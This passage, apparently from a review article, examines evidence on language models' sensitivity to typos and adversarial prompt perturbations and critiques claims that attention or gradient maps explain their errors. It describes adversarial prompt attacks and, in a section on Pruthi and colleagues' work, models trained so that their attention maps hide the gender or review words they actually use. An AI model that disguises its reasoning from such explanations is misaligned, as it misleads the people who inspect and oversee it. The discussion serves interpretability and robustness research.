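Two of LANTERN's apparent signs of robustness come from low clean scores. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four choices, clean scores ranged from 24% to 41% and typos had no clear effect. Models scoring near the 25% expected from guessing have little accuracy to lose. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten choices, Gemma-2-2B scored 7.35% on clean questions and 22.17% with typos, a PDR of −2.0. Kodavali and Singh count it among the most robust models on this benchmark. But 7.35% is below what guessing would give, so the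 gain more likely reflects a fault in the clean run than a benefit from typos.

### Why the findings conflict

At a typo rate of 10%, Zhao and colleagues found average losses of at most 6% in English, while the four open models in the 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues lost 15% to 23% of their average score. Different models can't fully explain this gap, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than 3% of its score on MMLU in LANTERN but 23% on PIQA in the 2026 study.

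One difference is where the typos fall. MulTypo never changes a number or the first letter of a word, whereas Zhu and colleagues allowed both. They added letter swaps to GSM8K problems that models had solved without typos. The models then got 77% wrong when a swap affected a number and 33% wrong when it didn't. Some of the extra failures shouldn't count as errors, since a problem with a different number has a different answer. But 33% is still far above the losses in the multilingual study, so changed numbers explain only part of the gap.

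The studies also differ in the text around the errors. LANTERN's clean answer choices may help a model recover a misspelled word in the question, as the choice "Circular reasoning" would help with "fallxcies". The multilingual study gave each model three solved examples with typo-free answers, which at least made the required format clear. No study varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

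Whether solved examples reduce the loss from typos seems to depend on which part of the input has the typos. Examples helped in PromptRobust, where the typos were in the instruction, which examples can replace. In their multilingual study, Zhao and colleagues put the typos in the question and found nearly the same loss with zero, one, three and five examples. Examples built from other questions can't supply a word that a typo has removed from this one.

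Results on instruction tuning are similarly split. Zhu and colleagues found that the tuned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters handled adversarial prompts better than the untuned version. Zhao and colleagues found that tuned models lost at least as many points as base models. In LANTERN's MMLU results with half the words altered, the tuned version lost more than the base version for Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but less for Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Tuning trains a model to follow instructions, so it could plausibly help with a damaged instruction without helping with a damaged question. Tuned models also tend to start from higher scores, so they can lose more points even when the percentage loss is the same. For example, a base model that falls from 20 to 14 and a tuned one that falls from 50 to 35 (invented figures) both lose 30%.

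The choice of measure also affects the disagreement about whether larger models are more robust. Kodavali and Singh see no clear link between size and robustness. In their MMLU results at the highest typo rate, Llama-3.2-1B lost 5.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 7.1, which makes the larger model look more fragile. But the smaller model lost more as a share of its clean score (12.0% against 10.5%) and as a share of its score above chance (26% against 17%), which agrees with the trend in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. The tuned Gemma-7B is an exception, since it lost more than the newer and smaller Gemma-2-2B on all of these measures.

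The effect of size is even harder to judge across model families. In PromptRobust, Flan-T5-large, with 0.8 billion parameters, had a PDR of 0.13, while Vicuna, with 13 billion, had a PDR of 0.69. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning or memorized training data may explain such differences. Within the Llama 2 family, they found that larger models usually did better on adversarial prompts, though a smaller model sometimes outperformed a larger one.

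## The claim that perturbed words draw the model's attention

PromptRobust also offers an explanation for the losses it measures. Zhu and colleagues mapped individual inputs, shading words darker the more they matter to the model, and compared the maps for clean and perturbed prompts. They conclude that adversarial prompts make models "shift their focus towards the perturbed elements thus producing wrong responses". This explanation is right only if the perturbed words gain the model's focus and that gain causes the errors.

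### The examples behind the claim

In the main example of a misspelled prompt, a model had to classify the sentiment of "i had to look away - this was god awful". With the clean instruction, it correctly answered "negative". DeepWordBug changed the instruction to "Servign as a sentimBnt envaluation model, Qetermine if the Iiven statemen is", followed by the two labels and "Classhfy", and the model gave no valid answer. According to Zhu and colleagues, the typos diverted its attention from "awful" to "Qetermine".

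The main example of added text uses CheckList, which puts a random string at the end of the instruction. The dataset labels the sample, "good film, but very glum", as positive. Adding "LKF0FZxMZ4" changed the model's answer from positive to negative. Zhu and colleagues say the string reduced the model's focus on the critical word "good".

Both examples allow other explanations. The misspelled instruction has typos in seven of its 16 words, so it is unclear why "Qetermine" in particular should be responsible. The model also failed to choose a label, rather than mistaking a bad review for a good one, which could mean that it no longer understood the instruction. In the other example, the review contains a negative word, "glum", as well as a positive one, so a model that answers "negative" may be relying on "glum" and not on the random string.

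The second map may also be unable to show focus moving from the string "LKF0FZxMZ4" to "good". In the earlier version of Zhu and colleagues' study, it appears to treat "LKF0FZxMZ4:good" as a single word with one colour, because the instruction and the review join without a space.

In another example, BERT-Attack changed "In the role of a sentiment analysis tool" to "how the role of a compliment analysis tool", and "classify this statement" to "mood this statement". The review contained a complaint about "the lazy people behind the camera", and the model's answer changed from negative to positive. In the clean map, the model focused mainly on "lazy". But the new instruction hardly makes sense, and a reader might expect a "compliment analysis tool" to find compliments. The new meaning of the words could have caused the error, regardless of where the model's attention went.

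### Attention by Gradient

Zhu and colleagues produced the published maps with a procedure they call Attention by Gradient. A gradient measures how fast the loss would change if part of the input changed slightly. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the whole input *x* and compute the loss for the correct answer *y*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each token.
3. Add up the gradients of all tokens that belong to the same word.
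4. Take the length, or norm, of the resulting vector, which gives one number per word.
5. Rescale the numbers so that the lowest in the input becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

In symbols, for a word *w* made up of tokens *t*:

$$g_w=\sum_{t\in w}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}[f_\theta(x),y]}{\partial t},\qquad s_w=\frac{\lVert g_w\rVert_2-\min_i\lVert g_{w_i}\rVert_2}{\max_i\lVert g_{w_i}\rVert_2-\min_i\lVert g_{w_i}\rVert_2}$$

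The published formula omits the norm signs around the minimum and maximum, but it only works with them. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and can't change slightly, so the gradient is presumably taken with respect to the token's vector.

This example uses the four-word input "Label this: awful film" and a version with the typo "Lbael". All the figures are invented, and the vectors have two numbers instead of thousands. If the tokeniser splits "Lbael" into "L", with the gradient (0.5, 0.1), and "bael", with the gradient (0.1, 0.7), the two gradients add up to (0.6, 0.8), which has a norm of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0. The table shows the norms and scores of all four words.

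| Word | Norm, clean | Score, clean | Norm, with typo | Score, with typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label / Lbael | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| this | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| awful | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

On a map, the dark colour would move from "awful" to "Lbael", as in the published example. The norm for "awful" is 0.5 in both versions, so the loss is equally sensitive to that word in both. The score for "awful" fell only because "Lbael" now sets the top of the scale.

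### Attention by Deletion

The other procedure, Attention by Deletion, works like the deletion score that attacks use to rank words, but takes the absolute change in loss:

$$s_{w_i}=\Big|\mathcal{L}[f_\theta(x),y]-\mathcal{L}[f_\theta(\hat{x}^{(i)}),y]\Big|$$

Here *x̂*<sup>(*i*)</sup> is the input without its *i*-th word. The tester then rescales the results from 0 to 1 in the same way. The misspelled four-word input might give these results:

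| Word removed | Loss | Absolute change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – | – |
| Lbael | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| this | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| awful | 1.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| film | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, that probability is 41% for the full input, 61% without "Lbael" and 18% without "awful". So "Lbael" lowered the probability and "awful" raised it, but both get a positive score because the formula takes the absolute value of the change. This matters for the attention claim because a typo could get a high score when the model had understood it. A model that recognised "Qetermine" as "determine" and relied on it would do worse without the word. Keeping the sign of the change, as the usual deletion score for attacks on single samples does, would separate words that hurt from words that help.

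In this example, the two procedures also identify different words as the most important. This can happen because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, while deletion removes the word completely. Zhu and colleagues report that their two procedures gave similar results on real inputs, but they give no figure for how similar. For simplicity, they discuss only the gradient maps.

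### Neither procedure reads attention weights

Both formulas use only the loss and how it responds to changes in the input. Neither includes attention weights, which belong to a particular head and layer, although Zhu and colleagues describe their analysis as a study of "attention weights" and use the same term in the captions of their maps.

Deletion shows this most clearly because it requires no access to the model's internals and would work just as well on a network without attention. Zhu and colleagues note that deletion is common in black-box attacks, where the attacker can't see attention weights.

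The gradient is more closely related to attention, because its calculation runs backwards through the attention steps in every layer. But the calculation also runs through the feed-forward networks and the direct connections around each step, and combines all these routes in one number. A word's gradient can therefore grow while the attention weights on it stay the same or fall, for instance if a feed-forward network responds more strongly to an unusual fragment.

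Scores of this kind are usually called saliency scores. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on tracing a model's output back to its input, lists gradient-based, perturbation-based and attention-based methods separately. PromptRobust's two procedures belong to the first two groups, although their names refer to attention. In the PromptBench software library, Zhu and colleagues still call this feature "attention visualization analysis".

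The maps are therefore evidence about which words the loss is sensitive to. If "focus" loosely means this kind of sensitivity, the claim could be true, but it would not directly describe what happens in the attention layers.

### What six pairs of maps can establish

The published evidence is six pairs of maps, each pair showing one sample under a clean prompt and a perturbed one. Zhu and colleagues chose four pairs in which the perturbation turned a right answer into a wrong or missing one, and two in which it did the opposite. They report no average over more inputs and don't name the model behind the maps. It can't have been ChatGPT or GPT-4, because the gradient method needs access to a model's internals, and theirs are not public.

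All four failures come from the same sentiment test, and only one of them involves misspellings. In another, translation replaced the whole instruction, so no particular perturbed word could have drawn the model's attention. The review in that example was the single word "bad", which the model labelled as positive.

The choice of outcomes is a bigger problem than the small number:

| Clean prompt | Perturbed prompt | Published pairs of maps |
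|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong or no valid answer | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

DeepWordBug's typos lowered ChatGPT's score by only 8% on average, so the great majority of its right answers presumably stayed right. If a typo becomes the darkest word on the map as often in those cases as when the model answers wrongly, the dark colour doesn't explain the errors.

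### What rescaling hides

Rescaling gives at least one word in every map a score of 1 and at least one a score of 0. If four words had norms of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, their scores would be 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The fourth word would seem important to the model and the first irrelevant, even though the loss was almost equally sensitive to all four.

Publishing the norms without rescaling would help, but wouldn't be enough, because the gradient of the loss also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose there are two labels, *p* is the probability of the correct one, and *m* is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two labels before it turns them into probabilities. With the usual loss, −ln *p*, the gradient for a token is

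$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial t}\right\rVert=(1-p)\left\lVert\frac{\partial m}{\partial t}\right\rVert$$

If *p* is 0.99 under the clean prompt and 0.30 under the perturbed one, the factor 1 − *p* rises from 0.01 to 0.70. Every word's norm would become 70 times larger even if no word's effect on *m* had changed. Rescaling usefully removes this common factor, but it also removes any real change in sensitivity that the words share. Measuring the gradient of *m* instead of the gradient of the loss would avoid the problem without rescaling.

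Summing the gradients of a split word's fragments can also inflate the scores of typos. If "Label" has the gradient (0.12, 0.16), its norm is 0.2. If a typo splits it into two fragments with that same gradient each, the sum is (0.24, 0.32) and the norm is 0.4. The score doubles before rescaling, although neither fragment matters more than the whole word did. Fragments with opposite gradients would cancel out, so splitting a word doesn't always raise its score. Zhu and colleagues don't report a check for this bias, such as a comparison with correctly spelled words of the same number of tokens.

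### High scores that the attack makes likely

Because the search methods start with the highest-ranked words, a word that DeepWordBug misspells probably mattered before the typo. "Determine" tells the model what to do, so it may have had a high score in the clean prompt too. In that case, part of the colour on "Qetermine" is due to the attack's choice of word rather than the typo.

TextBugger and BERT-Attack add a second source of bias because they keep the most harmful edit they try. A map that measures effects on the loss will therefore tend to highlight the edited word. This objection applies less to DeepWordBug, which doesn't test its misspellings.

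For strings added to a prompt, the deletion score is circular. Removing the string gives back the clean prompt, apart from small differences in punctuation, so the score before rescaling is

$$s_{\delta}=\Big|\mathcal{L}\big[f_\theta([P+\delta,x]),y\big]-\mathcal{L}\big[f_\theta([P,x]),y\big]\Big|$$

A string's score is the amount by which it changed the loss. If a string lowers the probability of the correct answer from 80% to 30%, the loss rises from 0.22 to 1.20 and the string's score is 0.98. If another string raises the probability from 30% to 80%, its score is also 0.98. A high score shows that the string changed the answer but can't explain why.

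These objections follow from how the attacks and formulas work, but nobody can tell from six pairs of maps how much of the colour on a perturbed word they explain.

### Similar maps for corrected answers

Perturbing a prompt sometimes improves the answer. In one published case, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first says that a minnow is swimming right below a duck and that "it" had better get away, and the second says that the duck had better get away. The second doesn't follow, because "it" is the minnow. The model got this wrong with the clean prompt and right when StressTest added "and true is true".

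Zhu and colleagues say that the added words increased the model's focus on the label "not_entailment", while it continued to attend to "minnow" and "duck". They acknowledge that they expected the opposite. Their account thus treats irrelevant text as a distraction or an aid to concentration depending on whether the answer gets worse or better.

The other corrected case uses a random string, the same kind of addition that supposedly drew attention away from "good". The task was to decide whether "What language is this?" and "What language is this in?" are equivalent. With the clean prompt the model said they were, and with "EAB4KP2NVY" added it said they weren't. The second answer counts as correct because it matches the dataset's label, but most people would probably say the two questions mean the same thing, so the string may have worsened the model's judgement even though it improved the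 score.

Such gains also appear in the averages. On the perturbed sentiment samples of AdvGLUE, GPT-4 scored 63.5% with clean prompts and 69.6% when CheckList's random strings were added. The difference is too small to show that random strings help, but it is consistent with a simpler explanation, that irrelevant text shifts uncertain answers in either direction.

A more careful version of the attention claim could cover both outcomes by holding that answers get worse when the relevant words lose influence and better when they gain it, whatever happens to the perturbed words. To test this, researchers would have to decide which words are relevant before they see the model's answer. In "good film, but very glum", the critical word is "good" only because the dataset's label is positive. If the label were negative, "glum" would seem just as obvious a choice.

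### General weaknesses of gradients and deletion

Even for a single input, saliency scores can be inaccurate measures of how much a word matters. Bau Lab lists gradient saturation and the choice of a baseline among the technical challenges of attribution methods.

Saturation means that the output has stopped responding to small changes, so the gradient is close to zero even for a word that matters. For example, a classifier might call a review negative as soon as it finds one strongly negative word. In "an awful, dreadful film", slightly weakening either "awful" or "dreadful" changes nothing, because the other word is enough by itself. Both words get a gradient of zero, although together they determine the answer. Deleting only one of them also leaves the answer unchanged, so deletion reveals their importance only if both are removed.

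The review in the "Qetermine" example has this kind of redundancy. "Had to look away" is also a sign of a negative review, so a low score for "awful" wouldn't prove that the model had ignored the word.

Deletion compares the original input with a baseline, which here is the same text with a word missing. Without "determine", the clean instruction reads "Serving as a sentiment evaluation model, if the given statement is", which is no longer grammatical, so part of the change in loss may come from the broken sentence and not from the missing word. Replacing the word with a marker for "unknown word" or a neutral substitute would give a different baseline and possibly a different score. For a misspelled word, the most informative baseline is often the correct spelling, because that comparison measures the effect of the typo itself.

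Computing the gradient takes less computation than deleting words one at a time. The gradient needs one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas deletion needs one run for each word plus one for the full input, or 31 runs for an input of 30 words.

### What the maps can show, and how to test the claim

The maps can still help a developer repair a particular prompt. The seven typos in the "Qetermine" prompt together caused the failure, and a high score for one of them suggests where to look first. The developer can then correct that word, leave the other six misspelled and see whether the model gives the correct answer again. The map saves time in choosing which word to correct, but the evidence comes from the result with the corrected prompt.

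To find out whether a shift in sensitivity goes with errors in general, researchers would need to compare the same words before and after the perturbation, across successes and failures. One way to do this is:

1. Misspell words chosen at random, so that the choice doesn't depend on their importance.
2. Have people mark the relevant words in each sample without seeing the model's answers.
3. Measure the sensitivity of *m* to the misspelled and the relevant words under both prompts, without rescaling.
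4. Compare the changes in samples where the answer went from right to wrong with those where it stayed right.
5. Repeat the comparison for answers that went from wrong to right.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 samples correctly with the clean prompt, and a typo makes 70 of these answers wrong (invented figures). In 42 of the 70 failures, or 60%, the misspelled word has gained influence and the relevant words have lost it. This supports the claim only if the shift is less common among the 830 answers that stayed right. If it appears in 498 of them, also 60%, the shift is unrelated to whether the model fails. If it appears in only 83, or 10%, the shift is strongly linked to failure.

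PromptRobust already divides prompts in a way that would have allowed a rough version of this test. In a separate analysis of word frequency, Zhu and colleagues called a prompt vulnerable if it lost more than 10% of its performance and robust otherwise, and counted the words in each group. For the grammar test, "answer" and "analyze" were more typical of vulnerable prompts, and "answering" and "detection" of robust ones. For a test of duplicate sentences, the two groups shared much of their vocabulary, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that a word's context matters more than its presence. They didn't compare the two groups' saliency scores.

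Even a strong link in such a comparison wouldn't show that the shift in attention causes the errors, since the shift could also result from them.

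## Whether attention weights can explain a prediction

PromptRobust's maps contain no attention weights, so an obvious improvement would be to map them. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether such a map would explain a prediction. The dispute began with small text classifiers, but it is relevant to any claim that a model failed because it attended to the wrong words.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

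Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights showed nothing about how the model works.

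A claim about the cause of an error needs a faithful explanation. The idea that typos divert a model's attention is plausible, perhaps because typos distract human readers, but that isn't evidence about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to how the model works, because anyone who already knew that wouldn't need an explanation. They also advise against using the correct labels to judge faithfulness, because those labels bring in human ideas of what the model should have done. PromptRobust relied on such an idea when it treated "good" as the critical word in "good film, but very glum".

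Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which don't always agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention step then gives each vector a weight and adds up the weighted vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

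If attention explains predictions, they reasoned, high weights should fall on the words that other measures identify as important. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The table shows the average τ for five of the datasets, with a range where the two classes differ. The "simple model" has no recurrent network, so each vector contains information about only one word.

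| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

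If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients order about 69% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On all but one dataset, gradients and deletion agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention. PromptRobust's two procedures could therefore give similar maps, as Zhu and colleagues report, even if neither matches the attention weights.

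Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletion aren't definitive measures of importance either, and that many irrelevant words in a text could lower τ by adding noise. But τ was much higher for the simple model, whose inputs contained the same irrelevant words, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the low values for BiLSTMs.

They also reasoned that different weights should lead to different predictions. For each text, they kept the trained model's vectors fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets of weights to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum.

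In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on "waste". The search found weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

The earlier "a young swan" example shows how this can happen. Its attention weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 on values of 1, 6 and 2 gave an output of 2.89. Weights of 0.542, 0.358 and 0.100 give the same output, although "swan" goes from the highest weight to the lowest. Infinitely many other sets of weights also give 2.89, because three weights are combined into a single number.

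The exception was the diabetes task. When the model had classified a patient as diabetic, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those records are such strong evidence that the prediction depends on them.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a less demanding test. They asked only whether attention weights show which vectors matter to the final layer, not how those vectors relate to the original words. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible labels. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the label changed.

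In the main models, which assign a weight to each sentence, removing the top-weighted sentence usually didn't change the label. In 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither this removal nor removing a randomly chosen sentence changed it. Redundancy explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. When only one of the two removals changed the label, it was usually the removal of the top-weighted sentence, so the weights did contain some information about importance.

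Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the label changed, and compared this with removing them in order of a gradient (how quickly the model's confidence in its decision changes with each weight). In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between positions, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. The attention order often did better than a random order, but it regularly missed the smallest set of items the decision depended on.

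In models that don't mix information between words before the attention step, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for the simple model and suggests that much of the difficulty in using attention as an explanation comes from the earlier part of the network. A recurrent network can spread information about "waste" into the vectors of nearby words, so a high weight on the position of "was" may partly be a weight on "waste".

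### Testing weights as part of a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence of weak correlation but reject the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from alternative weights. They argue that finding another explanation for a prediction doesn't refute the original one. For an average IMDb review, the model combines 179 weights into one number, so other combinations unsurprisingly produce the same result.

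Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that Jain and Wallace's search treated the attention weights as numbers it could set freely. In a real model, the attention step computes the weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace found separate weights for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that take the trained model into account.

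One test replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the model. This lowered its F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are right. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey-or-baseball task, where τ had been lowest. Because learned weights barely improved the score on the hockey-or-baseball task, they were unlikely to explain the model's predictions there.

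Another test compared eight copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, to see how much their attention weights varied naturally. For patients without diabetes, these weights already varied considerably, which makes the very different weights found by the search less remarkable.

The third test trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. It minimizes

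$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the adversary's predictions *ŷ<sub>a</sub>* are from the original's *ŷ<sub>b</sub>*, the second measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Training with this loss produced accurate models with quite different weights. On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with an average divergence of 0.41 between their weights. But most adversaries matched the original's predictions somewhat less closely as their weights moved further from the original's, so the search on individual texts had overstated how easily weights can be changed.

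For the last test, a diagnostic network, Wiegreffe and Pinter took attention weights from a trained model and gave them to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help it too. These are the simple network's F1 scores with weights from four sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
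| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were clearly better than the adversary's on every task except anemia, one of the four tested. On SST and IMDb, the adversary's weights were even worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anemia result partly to a few predictive words, which made it hard for the adversary to move its weights far.

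This is good evidence that learned weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. It shows which words are useful for the task, and the original BiLSTM may have used those words differently. The IMDb adversary in the table predicted sentiment about as well as the original. Its weights may have failed in the simple network because the adversary had moved information between positions, which the simple network can't do. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say their adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention.

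Later studies looked for conditions under which attention is more reliable. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), BiLSTMs with an older form of attention tended to give higher weights to vectors that carried more information about the output. The dot-product form that transformers use did this less well, and the order of nearly equal weights was unreliable in general. These results also concern the vectors, which may no longer correspond to single words.

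Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to preserve that correspondence by penalizing a BiLSTM when the vector at a position moved far from the vector of the word there. They conclude that this training can make attention a faithful guide. But they define faithful weights as those that fall on words a human reader considers relevant, a property Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility.

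### Models trained to hide what they use

An attention map can also be wrong about which words a model ignores. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), the experimenters picked words that a model needed for its task and trained it to keep its attention away from them. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\alpha_i\Big)$$

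*𝓘* is the set of chosen words and α<sub>*i*</sub> is the attention weight on word *i*. The penalty is zero if the chosen words hold none of the attention, 0.69λ if they hold half, and 4.6λ if they hold 99%.

The first task was to tell physicians from surgeons in short biographies, using a dataset adjusted so that gender was a useful clue. The second was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with labels based only on pronouns. In both, the chosen words were those that indicate gender. The third task was to judge the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the chosen words were all the words in the review. The table shows accuracy and the share of attention on the chosen words, with λ = 0.1 for the penalized models.

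| Task and model | Accuracy, words removed | Accuracy, normal | Attention, normal | Accuracy, penalized | Attention, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
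| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | under 0.01% |

In the last row, BERT was right 90.9% of the time with almost no measured attention on the review. The Wikipedia sentence contains no clue to the review's sentiment, so a model that ignored the review could only guess. With the penalty, however, the BiLSTM lost 16 points of accuracy on the same task.

Pruthi and colleagues also showed maps from the occupation models to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with the original attention and for none with the penalized model. They rated the misleading maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals, so the misleading maps were plausible but unfaithful.

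The models got around the penalty in at least two ways. In the BiLSTM, information moved from the pronouns to neighboring positions before the attention step. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time. The same change cut accuracy to about 50% in a simpler model that couldn't move information this way. That model had instead made the pronouns' vectors much larger, so even a tiny weight had a large effect. For example, a weight of 0.00245 on a value of 600 contributes as much as a weight of 0.245 on a value of 6.

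The experiment shows that a low weight on a word doesn't prove the model ignores it. If a typo lowers the attention weight on "awful", the model may still get the information it needs from another position. The experiment doesn't show how often attention maps are misleading in ordinary models, because those models have no such penalty.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

Most of these experiments used models with one attention step that mattered for the prediction. Llama-3.2-3B, a small modern language model, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it produces 672 sets of attention weights for one input. How researchers combine these weights can determine the result. In the unpenalized BERT model for occupations, the gender words received 13.9% of the attention averaged over the heads, but 99.7% in the head that attended to them most.

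Transformers also mix information between positions in every layer. By the middle layers, the last fragment of a misspelled word may hold information about the whole word, so a high attention weight on that fragment could mean that later positions are retrieving the correctly recovered word.

The value vectors vary in size too. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes to measure the size of what each position actually contributes:

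$$\lVert \alpha f(x)\rVert$$

Here α is the attention weight and *f*(*x*) is the transformed vector it multiplies. This would expose the trick of combining tiny weights with huge vectors. It still doesn't measure influence on the answer, because a large contribution can point in a direction that later layers don't use, or two contributions can cancel each other.

Finally, some positions, usually the first few tokens of the input, receive a lot of attention whatever their content. These are called attention sinks. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, noticed this effect while measuring how attention declines with distance. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average weight on a token 95 positions back was about 13% of the weight on a token five positions back. At 100 positions back it jumped to 367%, because in their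 samples that position could be the start of the text.

Leaving an attention sink out of the analysis can make it look as if a typo has drawn attention away from the relevant words when it hasn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first token is the sink and gets 0.80 of the attention, while the relevant words get 0.15 and an instruction word gets 0.05. After a typo in the instruction word, the shares are 0.72, 0.15 and 0.13, so the typo has gained attention only from the sink. But if a researcher leaves out the first token and rescales the rest to add up to 1, the share of the relevant words appears to drop from 0.75 to 0.54. If the researcher keeps the first token, a typo in the first word may get a high weight merely because of its position.

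### Tests on large language models

Recent studies have repeated parts of the debate with language models like those in use today, though much smaller than the largest. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared attention and gradient explanations in seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, removed or replaced the others, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

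$$\text{NSR}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input})-s(\text{empty input})}$$

The function *s* is the model's score for its prediction. In their example, a model scores "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive with 0.78, "gorgeous seductive" with 0.72 and an empty review with 0.50. The two words raise the score by 0.22 over the empty review and the full text raises it by 0.28, so the two words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the signal.

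They then repeated the test with 50 random sets of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so 50% is no better than chance. This comparison is needed because keeping a few random words may also preserve much of a prediction.

When the other tokens were deleted, attention's win rate ranged from 45% to 68% on short film reviews and from 44% to 95% on full-length reviews, depending on the model in the latter case. Across both kinds of explanation and four English datasets, 18 of 56 combinations did worse than chance, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. This is another reason to be cautious about PromptRobust's maps, which rank words by gradients, though the exact gradient method may differ.

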